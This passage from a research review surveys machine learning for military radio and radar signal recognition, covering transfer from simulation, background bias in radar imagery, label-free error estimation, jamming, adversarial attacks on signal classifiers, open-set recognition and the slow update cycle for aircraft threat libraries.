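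The tasks also differed. Morse code, fax and speech differ in speed and rhythm, and these differences are visible even in a distorted signal. The 24 modulations of RadioML include several sizes of QAM, which are already hard to tell apart and become harder with fading or a frequency error. Scholl's result therefore does not show that good simulation would be enough to tell 64-QAM from 256-QAM in the field.

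### Adapting a network with a little real data

If a network does badly on real signals, its owner can fine-tune it, which means retraining it on some of those signals. Joly and colleagues fine-tuned their network with between 0.1% and 100% of their real training recordings. If the four receivers collected equal shares, 0.1% is about 1,900 recordings, or 80 of each modulation. Joly and colleagues then compared the fine-tuned network with one of the same design that had no earlier training on simulated signals.

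The researchers plotted the recovery as a curve and gave no percentages. The fine-tuned network was at least as accurate as the other network at every amount of real data, and its advantage was clearest when real data were scarce. The simulated data, though nearly useless on their own, therefore reduced the number of real recordings needed. The test was stricter than most because it used a receiver that had supplied no training data. However, the same transmitters appeared in training and testing, and the whole experiment took place in one shielded room without outside interference.

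Safak, Demirel and colleagues (2026), in *Sub-6 GHz Over-the-Air AMC via Curriculum Fine-Tuned CNN-Transformers*, adapted a network from one real radio link to another. They first trained it to recognise 32 classes from 1.85 million recordings at 915 megahertz, using a cable to synchronise the two radios' clocks. They then removed the cable, moved to 4 gigahertz and retrained only the network's later layers, with five passes through the data at each of five distances between 25 and 75 centimetres. Accuracy was between 91.8% and 93.7%.

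Two classes in this test, QPSK and 4-QAM, have the same four constellation points, so no recogniser could separate them by their points. At 25 centimetres the network labelled 71% of the QPSK signals as 4-QAM, and this confusion lowers overall accuracy by about 3 percentage points. The scores are therefore close to the best possible, but they are weak evidence of how the network would perform in unfamiliar conditions, because the researchers tested each version at the distance where they had just retrained it.

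The highest scores came from the two distances at which Safak and colleagues had deliberately misaligned the antennas. They warn against concluding that misalignment is harmless. Those two distances came last, after the network had been retrained the most, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of misalignment from that of retraining. They had also expected to lose no accuracy by keeping the early layers fixed, but retraining the whole network gave slightly higher accuracy on average (93.1% against 92.7%).

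Fine-tuning needs labelled examples of the signals of interest from the new site, and a military listener may not have any. In *Measure Once, Train Often*, Trudeau, Chun and colleagues instead sent a known test signal between two radios at the site and calculated how the surroundings had changed each frequency. They then applied the same changes to clean simulated signals and trained a network on the result. They needed to transmit the eight target modulations at the site only to test the finished network.

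In an indoor laboratory, a transformer trained on plain simulated signals correctly identified about 40% of signals. With one to five channel measurements it reached 60% to 70%, and with 100 to 250 it reached about 80%. A smaller convolutional network levelled off at about 65%. A few measurements gave most of the gain because three patterns accounted for 90% of the variation in the channel. When the researchers added a ninth class, an early form of Wi-Fi, using the existing channel measurements, the network recognised about 82% of the new signals at 30 dB.

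Trudeau and colleagues summarise the gain as up to 51% of the accuracy lost between simulation and reality, although elsewhere they give 51% as the rise in accuracy itself. Ordinary simulated fading also closed much of the gap once they had tuned it to the room, which supports Scholl's finding. For intelligence work, the main difficulty is that someone has to transmit the test signal from roughly where the target will be, which is practical around a base or an airport but not across a front line.

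Moving a trained network between receivers may be easier than moving it from simulation to reality. *Real-World Considerations for RFML Applications* (2023), a Virginia Tech thesis, describes a test platform with nearly a hundred software-defined radios and reports successful transfers between them for both modulation recognition and emitter identification. This agrees with the small loss de Vrieze and colleagues measured when they changed the hardware.

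### Recognising the ground instead of the vehicle

A network can identify a vehicle in a radar image from the ground around it rather than from the vehicle itself. Shaya tested this by setting the central 96 by 96 pixels of each MSTAR image to zero, which removes the vehicle and leaves a frame of ground 16 pixels wide. A network trained and tested on these frames identified the missing vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% for guessing. On ATRNet-STAR, a network given images with the vehicle removed scored 63.3%, against 2.5% for guessing.

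A network can identify a vehicle from the ground around it if each vehicle stood on its own patch and the same patch appears in the training and test images. Shaya notes that Schumacher and colleagues warned of this in MSTAR in 2004 and 2005, but the details of how the military collected the images are not public. ATRNet-STAR has several scenes, but its main test divides the images at random, so training and test images still share the same ground. A small part of the ATRNet-STAR score could also come from where the vehicle sits in the image. When Shaya gave a network only the position of the blanked square, it scored 5.2%.

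These results show that the ground contains enough information to identify most vehicles, but not how much an ordinary network uses it, because Shaya trained a separate network on the blanked images. Networks that saw only the vehicle and its immediate surroundings also did well, with 98.5% accuracy on MSTAR and 87.3% on ATRNet-STAR. An earlier MSTAR study that Shaya cites gives better evidence of how much networks use the ground. Removing it from the images cut a trained network's accuracy from 98% to 33%, though part of that drop may have occurred because the network had never seen blank surroundings in training.

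Changing the scene directly tests how much a model relies on the ground in the image. ATRNet-STAR has an official test for this, with training images from sandstone and bare soil and test images from a factory, a city and woodland. Shaya ran it with three versions of the images.

| What the network could see | Scenes used in training | New scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Vehicle and nearby ground only | 94.7% | 30.8% |
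| Ground only | 75.6% | 6.9% |

Masking the background raised accuracy in new scenes by 8 points, so the background was causing some of the errors there. But most of the loss in accuracy remained, perhaps partly because the mask kept a square of 80 by 80 pixels. The typical vehicle fills a box of about 45 by 45, so about two-thirds of the visible area was still ground. Walls and trees may also change the vehicle's own echo by blocking part of it or adding reflections, which a mask cannot undo.

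Training on more radar images did not solve the problem. SARATR-X, the network pretrained on radar images, scored 79.2% on MSTAR with the vehicle removed, about 6 points more than the network pretrained on photographs, although the two had tied on whole images. In new scenes, SARATR-X identified 16.8% of whole images correctly. In the benchmark's own paper, it did slightly better than the other network in new scenes (19.5% against 16.5%), so the ranking depends on the training recipe, but scores were very low in both studies.

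### Viewing angles and missing vehicles

A vehicle's appearance also changes with the angle at which the radar looks down. A vehicle 2 metres high casts a radar shadow about 7.5 metres long at 15 degrees and 1.2 metres at 60 degrees. The bright points in the image also come from different surfaces as the angle changes. Shaya trained networks on every combination of one, two or three of the four angles in ATRNet-STAR and tested them on the remaining angles. Each network had 230 training images per vehicle, however many angles it covered, so that adding angles did not add data.

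| Gap to the nearest training angle | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| 15° | 57% |
| 30° | 39% |
| 45° | 26% |

A network trained and tested at the same single angle scored between 83% and 89%. Accuracy varied widely when the two angles differed. Networks trained at 30 degrees and tested at 45, or the reverse, scored over 70%, but no network trained at another angle exceeded 42% at 60 degrees. Training on more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer images. At a gap of 15 degrees between training and test angles, accuracy was 57.9% with one training angle and 56.3% with three. Shaya did not test whether more angles would help if each one had plenty of data.

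Military reference libraries have gaps because nobody has images of every vehicle from every angle. Shaya simulated this by training a network on images from two angles but leaving out the second angle for 10 of the 40 vehicles. He then tested whether the network could recognise those 10 from the second angle. He ran the test four times so that each vehicle's second angle was left out once.

| Training angle of the missing vehicles | Test angle | Accuracy if no vehicle had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the 10 missing vehicles if the other 30 had them |
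|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 45° | 71.0% | 68.6% |
| 15° | 45° | 41.0% | 28.7% |
| 15° | 60° | 22.4% | 9.0% |

Adding the other 30 vehicles to the library made the missing ones harder to recognise. Shaya suggests that the network associates the general look of images taken at 60 degrees with the vehicles it was trained on at that angle. It assigned 89.5% of the missing vehicles' 60-degree images to one of those 30, compared with the 75% expected from guessing evenly among all 40.

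An operator would have little warning of this, because the same network identified the 30 library vehicles correctly 68.6% of the time and gave every target the name of a library vehicle. If the missing vehicle is a civilian lorry and the library contains a similar missile carrier, the mistake could be deadly. Shaya proposes a safeguard that doesn't require a better network. The radar's viewing angle is always known, so the system can compare it with the closest angle in the library for each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large.

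### Estimating a radar detector's errors without labels

Conditions for radar detectors at sea change with the weather. One remedy is to train a separate detector for each sea state, a level on a standard scale of wave height. Zang and colleagues did this for four sea states in their study of background-guided training and found similar detection rates in all four at a false alarm rate of 10⁻⁵. This suggests that rough seas are not much harder for a detector trained on them, but it does not show how well a detector works in a sea state it was not trained on.

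Operators would want to know when a detector has become unreliable, but they can't count its mistakes in real time because they don't know which echoes came from targets. In *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments*, Zang, Lin and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to estimate the error rate from the detector's outputs alone.

The simplest method uses average confidence. For each echo, the network gives a probability to each class, and the highest of these is its confidence. The estimated error rate over N echoes is

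E = (1/N) × Σ (1 − highest class probability for echo i)

If the network's confidence averages 97%, its estimated error rate is 3%. This estimate is right only if the network is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 90% confidence are correct 90% of the time, and likewise at every other level. Networks often become overconfident when the data change and may give high probabilities to wrong answers.

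An error rate estimated from a detector's average confidence can be wrong. Suppose half the cells a detector examines contain targets, but in rough seas it labels every cell as clutter with 97% confidence. The estimated error rate is 3%, but the true rate is 50%, because the detector has missed every target.

The detector in this example found no targets when half the cells should contain one, and that mismatch is the warning sign. Zang and colleagues built their method on this comparison. They take a list of labels in the same proportions as the training data, here 500 "target" and 500 "clutter", and pair each output with one label. With two classes, each pair's mismatch score is one minus the probability that the network gave to that label. The method finds the pairing with the lowest total score, a calculation called optimal transport, and uses the average score as the estimated error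 rate.

In the example, 500 outputs are paired with "clutter" at a distance of 0.03 each, and the other 500 must be paired with "target" at a distance of 0.97 each. The average distance is 0.50, which matches the true error rate. Average confidence uses the same calculation without the fixed list, so each output is paired with its most likely label and the estimated error can never be higher than it is with the list. The researchers also prove that, if the proportions in the list are right, their estimate is at least half the mismatch between the detector's proportions and the true ones, so it cannot fall to nearly zero when the detector has become badly biased.

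The tests used 71 recordings made by the Yantai coastal radar over three days, in sea states 2 to 5. The researchers trained eight detectors, each on a single recording, and applied each one to the other 70. To stop the many easy recordings from dominating the result, they grouped the tests by true error rate, averaged the size of the misjudgement within each group, and gave each group equal weight in the final average.

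| Method | Average misjudgement, target or clutter | Average misjudgement, five classes |
|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 32.2 points | 38.3 points |
| Share of outputs below a confidence threshold | 27.1 points | 31.8 points |
| Optimal transport | 3.8 points | 9.5 points |
| Optimal transport with a cost threshold | 2.2 points | 6.2 points |

The last method counts the share of pairs whose cost exceeds a threshold, so a few extreme outputs cannot distort the estimate. The researchers set the threshold using labelled data from the original recording. Average confidence was fairly accurate when the sea had changed little, but least accurate when the detector was failing badly, which is when an operator most needs a warning.

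The method assumes that the proportions of targets and clutter stay the same as in training. That held in the experiment but is doubtful at sea, where ships come and go. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of target and clutter cells is used where one cell in a thousand holds a target. Even if it made no mistakes, it would label 99.9% of cells as clutter, and the method would estimate an error rate of about 50%. An operator would need to know roughly how many targets to expect.

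Zang and colleagues acknowledge that the method also cannot detect errors that leave the proportions unchanged. If the detector in the example labelled 250 targets as clutter and 250 clutter cells as targets, all with 97% confidence, the method would estimate an error rate of 3%, but the true rate would be 50%.

The error rate is also a coarse measure for a radar that examines millions of cells. If false alarms rose from one in 100,000 clutter cells to one in 1,000, they would flood the operator, but the overall error rate would change by only about 0.1 percentage points. That is much less than the 2.2 points by which the method's estimates are off on average.

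## Deception, jamming and unfamiliar signals

A new receiver or a rougher sea changes signals by accident, but in a conflict an opponent also changes them on purpose. The opponent can jam a signal with noise or send false ones, which affects every kind of receiver. An opponent who expects a neural network to classify a signal can also make a small, calculated change to it so that the network mislabels it. A recogniser can also fail without deliberate interference, when it receives a kind of signal that was missing from its training data. These problems need separate tests, because a recogniser that copes with noise may still easily mislabel a signal altered by a calculated change.

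### Jamming, decoys and recognising them

A noise jammer transmits random energy on the frequencies its victim uses. A jammer carried by a radar's target has an advantage, because its signal only has to travel one way, while the radar's pulse has to reach the target and return. Suppose the jamming is 100 times stronger than the echo at 100 kilometres. At 10 kilometres the jamming has grown by a factor of 100 and the echo by 10,000, so the two are equal and the radar begins to detect the target.

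A constant false alarm rate detector responds to noise jamming by raising its threshold, because its reference cells also contain the jamming. This keeps false alarms off the display but hides weaker targets. A learned detector has no such built-in response. If the recordings used to set its threshold contained no jamming, nobody knows in advance whether jamming will hide targets or fill the display with false ones.

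Deception creates believable signals instead of noise. A jammer that records a radar's pulse and returns it 10 microseconds late produces a false target 1.5 kilometres behind the real one. Chaff and metal reflectors produce false echoes without transmitting, which Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, call passive jamming. No recogniser can tell a perfect copy from the original by its waveform, because the two are identical. The radar needs other evidence, such as whether the supposed target moves like an aircraft.

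A radar can respond better if it can identify the type of jamming. Changing frequency avoids noise in a narrow band, but helps little against noise spread over the radar's whole frequency range or a jammer that copies each new pulse. Huang and colleagues list identifying interference among the aims of signal recognition for radar. The method for recognising jamming is the same as for radar waveforms. In a picture of energy over time and frequency, narrowband noise appears as a stripe, a sweeping jammer as a sloping line and wideband noise as an even haze. A copied pulse is harder to recognise because it looks like an echo.

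High accuracy on a fixed list of simulated jamming types would be weak evidence about performance in a conflict, because an opponent has good reason to use a type that isn't on the list. Zhou and colleagues name stable performance under jamming as one requirement for recognising targets in radar images, but the standard MSTAR vehicle test contains no jamming.

### How a small change can fool a network

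Let f(x) be the label that a network gives to a recording x. An adversarial example is a slightly altered recording x + δ for which

f(x + δ) ≠ f(x), with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here δ is the change to the input, called a perturbation, ‖δ‖ is its size and ε is the largest size allowed. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker's aim as finding the perturbation within this limit that gives the network the highest loss. The attack changes the input to raise the same loss that training lowers by adjusting the network's parameters.

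A simplified example shows why a small calculated change to a signal can be enough to mislead a network. Suppose the network's score is a weighted sum of the 2,048 numbers in a recording of 1,024 I/Q samples, with weights of equal size. Random noise raises the score through some numbers and lowers it through others, so most of the effects cancel, and the total change is typically about 45 times the effect of one number. A calculated change moves the score in the same direction through every number, so the total is 2,048 times the effect of one number. Noise would need about 2,000 times as much power, or 33 dB more, to move the score as far.

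This figure doesn't carry over to real networks, which are more complicated. But the early study *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification* (2018) also found that a calculated attack needed much less transmit power than conventional noise jamming.

Research on adversarial images usually limits changes so that people can't see them. People rarely look at raw radio signals, so Sandler, Relich and colleagues (2022), in *Real-time Over-the-air Adversarial Perturbations for Digital Communications using Deep Neural Networks*, instead require that the intended receiver can still decode the message. The "attacker" in these studies is often a sender trying to protect its own communications. In *Adversarial Examples in RF Deep Learning* (2019), for example, a sender disguises a BPSK signal as QPSK so that a jammer with a learned recogniser won't react to it.

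### What the air does to an attack

Researchers who attack an image recogniser can often change its input directly. A radio perturbation has to travel to the receiver first. If a separate transmitter sends it, the receiver records

r = h ∗ x + g ∗ δ + n

where x is the original signal, n is noise, and h and g describe how the two paths distort what they carry. The symbol ∗ means that the path acts as a filter on the waveform. The attacker chooses δ but doesn't control g and may not know it. At 5 gigahertz, a path only 3 centimetres longer turns the perturbation upside down, and it may then push the network towards the right answer.

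Timing is also uncertain. A receiver that takes ten million samples a second records one sample in the time a radio wave travels 30 metres, so a difference in distance can shift the perturbation along the recording. The attacker doesn't know when the receiver will start recording, and a perturbation calculated for one signal may be ready only after that signal has passed. Attacks on learned radar receivers face the same difficulties. *Bridging Digital Deception and Physical Fidelity* (2026) notes that shifts in timing and phase, together with noise, easily defeat attacks designed on a computer.

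Researchers deal with much of this by calculating a universal perturbation, a single pattern that works on many signals and need not line up with any of them. It is less effective than a perturbation designed for one signal, but the attacker can prepare it in advance.

An attack that fools an eavesdropper is of little use to the sender if it also garbles the message. *Evaluating Adversarial Evasion Attacks in the Context of Wireless Communications* (2019) argues that tests should report the bit error rate, the share of bits that the intended receiver gets wrong, as well as the recogniser's mistakes.

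### From simulation to transmission

In *Generalized Wireless Adversarial Deep Learning*, Restuccia, D'Oro and colleagues (2020) attacked the plain convolutional network that O'Shea and colleagues had designed for the 24 modulations of RadioML 2018. They assumed an attacker who knew the network completely, and they simulated the path from the attacker to the receiver. The network's accuracy fell from 60% without an attack to about a third of that when the simulated path had no fading, and to about half with fading and a strong signal. They included limits on power and bit errors in their equations, but reported no bit error rates because their datasets were fixed recordings.

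*Over-the-Air Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Modulation Classifier over Wireless Channels* (Kim, 2020) used a mathematical model of the signal path, with fading and shadowing. The phrase "over-the-air" in a title therefore does not always mean that anyone transmitted the attack.

With US Navy funding, Sandler and colleagues transmitted signals with an added perturbation between two radios 1.2 to 4.9 metres apart. The network's accuracy fell substantially, while random noise of the same strength had little effect. Moving the radios further apart within this range changed accuracy by less than 1%. With a perturbation 14 dB weaker than the signal, or about 4% of its power, the bit error rate was less than 1% higher than with equally strong noise. Sending the perturbation from a separate, unsynchronised transmitter made it only moderately less effective.

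The conditions still favoured the attack. A cable kept the two radios' clocks in step, which removed the frequency mismatch that real radios have, and the transmitted RadioML signals all had an SNR above 25 dB. In a simulation that added noise after the perturbation, enough noise completely cancelled the effect of the universal patterns. Perturbations calculated separately for each signal withstood much more noise but take too long to compute for live use.

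*Real-World Adversarial Attacks on RF-Based Drone Detectors* (Gazit, Itzhakev and colleagues, 2025) describes an experimental attack on detectors that listen for a drone's radio link. These detectors turn the received signal into an image of its energy over time and frequency, and an image-recognition network then finds and labels the drones in it. The researchers trained five such networks on recordings of four drone models. They then calculated a repeating interference signal meant to hide one model, the Mavic 2 Zoom, and leave the others detectable. For the attack, they used substitute networks of the same five designs, trained on separate recordings.

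The researchers transmitted the interference in an office. The table shows the range across the five networks.

| Distance from receiver | Target drone's signals missed, no attack | Target drone's signals missed, under attack | Other drones' signals missed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m | 0.4% to 3.9% | 71.5% to 100% | 2.9% to 6.9% |
| 5 m | 0.2% to 5.2% | 90.7% to 100% | 3.7% to 16.0% |
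| 7 m | 1.3% to 9.6% | 87.5% to 100% | 3.3% to 18.3% |

The miss rate reached 99% or more in 11 of the 15 tests. The drones were switched on but idle, and the target stayed on one known channel.

Gazit and colleagues' tests in software suggest that the attack was less complete than these figures imply. These tests used average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and counts weak detections as well as confident ones. The same interference lowered the Mavic 2 Zoom's score from 0.90–0.98 to 0.23–0.54. The miss rates in the table count a drone as missed whenever the network's confidence is below 0.4, so a lower threshold might have recovered some detections, though with more false alarms. Results also varied by drone. With interference designed to hide the Mavic Pro, two of the five networks still scored 0.90 and 0.92.

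### Attacks on radio fingerprints

Networks that identify individual transmitters rely on much smaller signal differences than modulation recognisers do, so small perturbations should disrupt them more easily. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, tested this on recordings of ten LoRa devices, low-power radios used for sensors. An attacker with full knowledge of the network cut its accuracy from 97.6% to 5.2% using a perturbation with a thousandth of the signal's power. Noise of the same power made almost no difference. In the most realistic test, the attacker had different devices and a different network, but the target network still misidentified 81.7% of the packets.

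Ma and colleagues used real recordings, but they added the perturbation in software to the processed image that the network receives, rather than transmitting it. An attacker in the field would need a waveform that produced the same change after transmission, reception and processing, and the study did not show that one exists.

In *Replicating the Signature*, Albousayri and Hamdaoui (2026) describe an attack that imitates a chosen Bluetooth device without access to the victim's receiver or network. The attack estimates the device's hardware flaws from intercepted signals and reproduces them in a signal that carries the attacker's own message. They criticise earlier studies for giving the attacker access to the victim's network and for skipping the transmission. They tested their own attack over the air, with and without a clear line of sight, and report a success rate more than 80% higher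 than that of earlier methods.

The result matters for any system that treats a radio fingerprint as proof of identity. Every transmission contains the flaws that make up the fingerprint, so anyone within range can record them, and the owner can't change them as easily as a password.

### Reflectors that disguise a vehicle

An attacker can change a radar image by changing what the radar illuminates. Lemeire and colleagues, with US Air Force funding, simulated metal corner reflectors on and around the vehicles in the MSTAR images. The network they attacked correctly identified 99.6% of unaltered test images. Four reflectors in calculated positions made it mislabel an average of 69.1% of the images it had previously got right, across the vehicle types, and eight raised this to 82.2%. Four reflectors in random positions, arranged so that one was still visible from every side, caused errors only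 7.4% of the time, so the calculated positions mattered much more than the extra bright spots.

The attacker in these tests did not know the radar's viewing direction. When the attacker knew it exactly, a single reflector fooled the network up to 99.2% of the time, but the researchers had calculated the reflector's position on the same image they used for the test. Lemeire and colleagues say that earlier work on physical attacks consistently assumed the attacker knew the viewing direction.

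They also say that nobody has physically demonstrated such an attack on a radar imaging system. Their simulation leaves out shadows and echoes that bounce between the reflectors and the vehicle. Reflectors placed at the calculated positions might block the vehicle's moving parts or sensors, and the arrangement stops working as intended if the vehicle moves relative to them. Attackers would usually lack access to the network they want to fool. Reflectors designed against one network generally fooled others less often, although the success rate reached 76.9% for one combination.

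Other attacks on radar images remain digital. Zhang, Qin and Wang (2026), in *Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection*, designed theirs to resemble what an electronic jammer could do, but say only that it could potentially be used physically. *SRAW-Attack* (2026) attributes networks' vulnerability partly to relying too much on the background, which fits Shaya's finding that a network could identify most MSTAR vehicles from the surrounding ground alone.

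### Defences

The best-known defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network throughout training and teach it the correct labels for the altered examples. Wickramasinghe and colleagues trained three networks this way on the ten MSTAR vehicles, then let an attacker with full knowledge of the network change each pixel by up to about 3% of the brightness range. The network with the best score on unaltered images identified 97.6% of them correctly and 75.7% of the attacked ones. Another identified 94.8% of the unaltered images and 83.8% of the attacked ones. On a harder set with five classes of ship, the first network identified 54.5% of the unaltered images and 42.4% of the attacked ones.

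The defence is probably less effective than these results suggest, because the networks were tested on a stronger version of the same attack they were trained on. *A JiT-Based Denoising Defense Method Against Adversarial Examples* (2026) notes that adversarial training usually protects poorly against unfamiliar types of attack and takes a lot of computation. It proposes a network that cleans the signal before it reaches the recogniser.

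*Robust Eavesdropping in the Presence of Adversarial Communications for RF Fingerprinting* (2025) also uses cleaning as its defence. It reports that a transmitter that knows how an eavesdropper processes the signal can fool the eavesdropper's recogniser. Any fixed defence has this weakness, because an attacker who learns of it can allow for it when calculating the deceptive signal.

A system can flag suspicious inputs for an analyst instead of trying to label every altered one correctly. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) detected manipulated MSTAR images with a network that measures its own uncertainty. It caught over 80% of them and wrongly flagged fewer than 20% of the unaltered images. If one image in a thousand were manipulated, an analyst using a system with rates of exactly 80% and 20% would have to check about 250 flagged images for each manipulated one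 it caught.

### Would attacks work in the field?

The main reason to doubt that these attacks would work in practice is how they were tested. *To See or Not to See* (2025), a review of radio fingerprinting, found that many attack studies were simulations that never sent a signal over the air. *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders* (2026) assumed perfect synchronisation and placed the perturbation directly at the receiver's antennas. It describes its result as a weakness in the receiver model, not an attack that someone could carry out. Another simulation, *Evolutionary-based Transfer Learning for Physical Attack on End-to-End Autoencoder Communications* (2026), found that fading, timing errors and distance all weaken an attack on learned communication links.

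Some of the supposed obstacles to fooling these networks have proved smaller than expected. According to *The Day-After-Tomorrow* (2023), no available hardware could alter another transmitter's signal in flight, but Sandler's and Gazit's groups fooled networks without doing so, by adding an independent signal. In *SATversary* (2025), a study of satellite fingerprinting, simulated jamming worked about as well or better when the attacker ignored phase alignment. Military researchers are also interested in the technique. In *Dual-Domain Constraints* (2025), Wen, Ke and Wang of China's National University of Defense Technology design perturbations to hide a sender's own signals from interception.

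Distance remains the most serious untested obstacle. If a drone carried its own source of interference, the signal and the perturbation would both weaken with distance, but the receiver's noise would not. The perturbation in Gazit and colleagues' tests was 10 dB below the signal, so it would be only as strong as the noise once the signal's SNR fell to 10 dB. It might then have little effect, although the recogniser would also be less reliable at that range.

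Public evidence shows that attacks over the air work across a room against networks similar to ones the attacker has studied, but not that they work over kilometres against an unknown military receiver. The lack of public field tests is only weak evidence that they would fail under those conditions, since armed forces would have little reason to publish a success. An opponent may also not need to calculate an attack, because ordinary changes in conditions already mislead many recognisers.

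### Signals that aren't on the list

A recogniser that must choose from a fixed list of emitter types misidentifies every new type. Its confidence score may not reveal the error, because the softmax function makes the probabilities add up to 100% whatever the signal is.

Suppose a recogniser knows three radars, A, B and C, and a signal from a new radar gets scores of 4, 1 and 0. Softmax turns these into 94%, 5% and 2%. Scores of −6, −9 and −10 would give the same percentages, because softmax depends only on the differences between scores. The 94% therefore shows that the signal resembles A much more than B or C, but not that it closely resembles A.

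Open-set recognition lets a classifier answer "none of these". The simplest method rejects a signal when the classifier's highest probability is below a threshold, but this would accept the new radar in the example. Another method converts each signal into an embedding, as Henneke and Kurth's network did, and rejects a signal whose embedding is far from those of every known type. Another option is to train a network to rebuild known signals and reject any signal it rebuilds badly, much as Bai and colleagues' radar detector treats a badly rebuilt echo as a possible target.

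All these methods need a threshold, and moving it reduces one type of error but increases another. The invented figures below assume that the distances for known and unknown signals follow two bell curves of equal width, with centres two standard deviations apart.

| Threshold | Known signals needlessly rejected | Unknown signals wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1% | 63% |
| Medium | 5% | 36% |
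| Strict | 36% | 5% |

Henneke and Kurth's results on real signals show the same trade-off. At their strict threshold, the best kind of network found only 58% of the true matches, so a receiver with one stored example of each known type would wrongly reject about 42% of known signals. Storing several examples of each type would reduce that share, but each extra example would also increase the chance that an unknown signal matches by accident.

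The results of an open-set test also depend on which signals the researchers treat as unknown. A recogniser trained only on phase modulations can easily reject Morse code, but one trained on 16-QAM has difficulty rejecting 64-QAM. The second case is more like encountering a new version of an existing military radar, which may differ only slightly from the version in the threat library.

The best threshold for rejecting a signal as unknown depends on the user. An intelligence service looking for new emitters can store and examine many signals that were rejected needlessly. An aircrew can't do this in flight, and a warning receiver that often labels signals "unknown" gives the crew little to act on. An opponent could exploit this by transmitting many harmless but unfamiliar signals until operators loosen the threshold or start to ignore the rejections.

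## Trials and use by armed forces

Public information about systems in service comes mainly from makers, military users and independent testers, and some of these sources deserve more trust than others. Makers announce successful tests and choose which results to publish. Military users often describe problems openly but keep performance figures secret. Independent testers have no product to sell, but they also keep many of their findings secret.

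The main independent tester in the United States is the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), a Pentagon office that reports to Congress on whether new equipment works. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the office judged four of the eleven systems it could assess to be operationally effective, compared with 89 of 167 over the previous nine years. These figures cover all kinds of military equipment.

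### How a receiver matches a radar to its library

Vedula, Tingstad and colleagues (2023) compare the classical way of identifying a radar to a memory game in *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum*, a RAND study commissioned by the US Air Force. They interviewed the people who do this work. Operators at first measured each signal by hand and looked it up in printed tables of known radars. Computers later took over the comparison, and the tables became mission data files, which store the expected characteristics of each threat and sometimes a response to it. Older warning receivers recorded a handful of measurements per signal, while modern ones may record hundreds.

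The invented entries below show how matching works with just three measurements.

| Library entry | Frequency | Gap between pulses | Pulse length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar A, guides missiles | 9.2–9.6 GHz | 0.08–0.12 ms | 0.3–0.5 µs |
| Radar B, ship navigation | 9.3–9.5 GHz | 0.4–1.2 ms | 0.1–1.0 µs |

A signal at 9.4 GHz with a gap of 0.10 milliseconds and a pulse length of 0.4 microseconds fits only radar A, so the receiver warns the crew. If radar A's operators switch to a new mode with a gap of 0.2 milliseconds, the signal fits neither entry and the receiver can only report an unknown signal. A programmer could widen radar A's range of gaps to 0.08–0.5 milliseconds to cover the new mode. But a ship's navigation radar with a gap of 0.45 milliseconds would then fit both entries, and passing ships might trigger missile warnings.

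This approach worked while radars changed slowly and hardware fixed their waveforms. Vedula and colleagues warn that it fails against low-probability-of-intercept and software-based radars, some of which imitate digital communications or generate waveforms that nobody has recorded.

A new library entry is not always enough to deal with such radars. A mission data file can describe only the kinds of characteristics its designers allowed for. If it cannot describe a radar without a regular gap between pulses, engineers must change the aircraft's own software, which takes much longer.

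### Why an update takes months

An update starts when an aircraft, ship or ground station records an unfamiliar signal. Analysts study the recording, store their findings in a shared database, and combine them with other intelligence into a description of the radar. Programmers turn the description into a new mission data file, testers check it, and maintenance crews load it onto each aircraft. Vedula and colleagues asked the specialists responsible for each step how long it took.

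| Step | Emergency update for one radar | Typical | Slowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Analyse the recording | Immediate to 1 hour | 1 to 4 days | 3 months |
| Store and share the results | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Build a description of the radar | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the new data file | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if intelligence is missing |
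| Load it onto aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

These figures are recollections from interviews in 2020 and 2021, not timed measurements. The typical figures add up to about seven months from the recording to the finished data file, before testing. The specialists estimated that testing takes about 12 months for a typical F-16 update and 6 months for the F-35, although a data file alone needs much less testing than new aircraft software. The researchers estimate that even an urgent data file update for a single known threat can take weeks or months, and that an update to the aircraft's software can take nearly two years.

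They argue that the Air Force needs to update its systems within seconds to minutes when facing the most advanced radars. Cutting the time from seven months to three minutes would mean updating about 100,000 times faster, so doing the same steps a little faster will not be enough.

The delays have several causes:

- The Air Force has too few specialists, and some intelligence updates wait months to enter the database. Computers for simulating threats are also scarce and slow.
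- Many aircraft that fly close to enemy radars cannot record or store what their receivers pick up. In other cases the manufacturer controls the data, or secrecy rules prevent the people who need it from seeing it.
- Each type of receiver measures signals slightly differently, so engineers have to repeat much of the work for each one.
- A faulty data file can change how an aircraft behaves, so testers cannot skip the safety checks.

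Programmers sometimes avoid the longer software update by adding a workaround to the data file so that the receiver responds correctly. Vedula and colleagues warn that these workarounds can conflict with later software updates.

They also argue that automating one step mostly shifts the delay to the next. By their own figures, a perfect signal recogniser that eliminated the analysis step, which typically takes four days, would shorten the seven-month process by about 2%. Learned recognition could save much more time if it worked on the aircraft and could handle a new radar without waiting for an update, but that is a much harder task than the benchmarks test.

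### The F-15's warning and jamming suite

The Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System (EPAWSS) warns F-15 crews of radars, locates the radars, and can respond with jamming or decoys. BAE Systems makes it, and Boeing fits it to the aircraft. The Air Force finished the main operational tests of EPAWSS in January 2024. That April, BAE Systems said in *Eagle Passive Active Warning Survivability System for F-15 aircraft completes operational testing* (2024) that the tests had validated the system's "game-changing capabilities".

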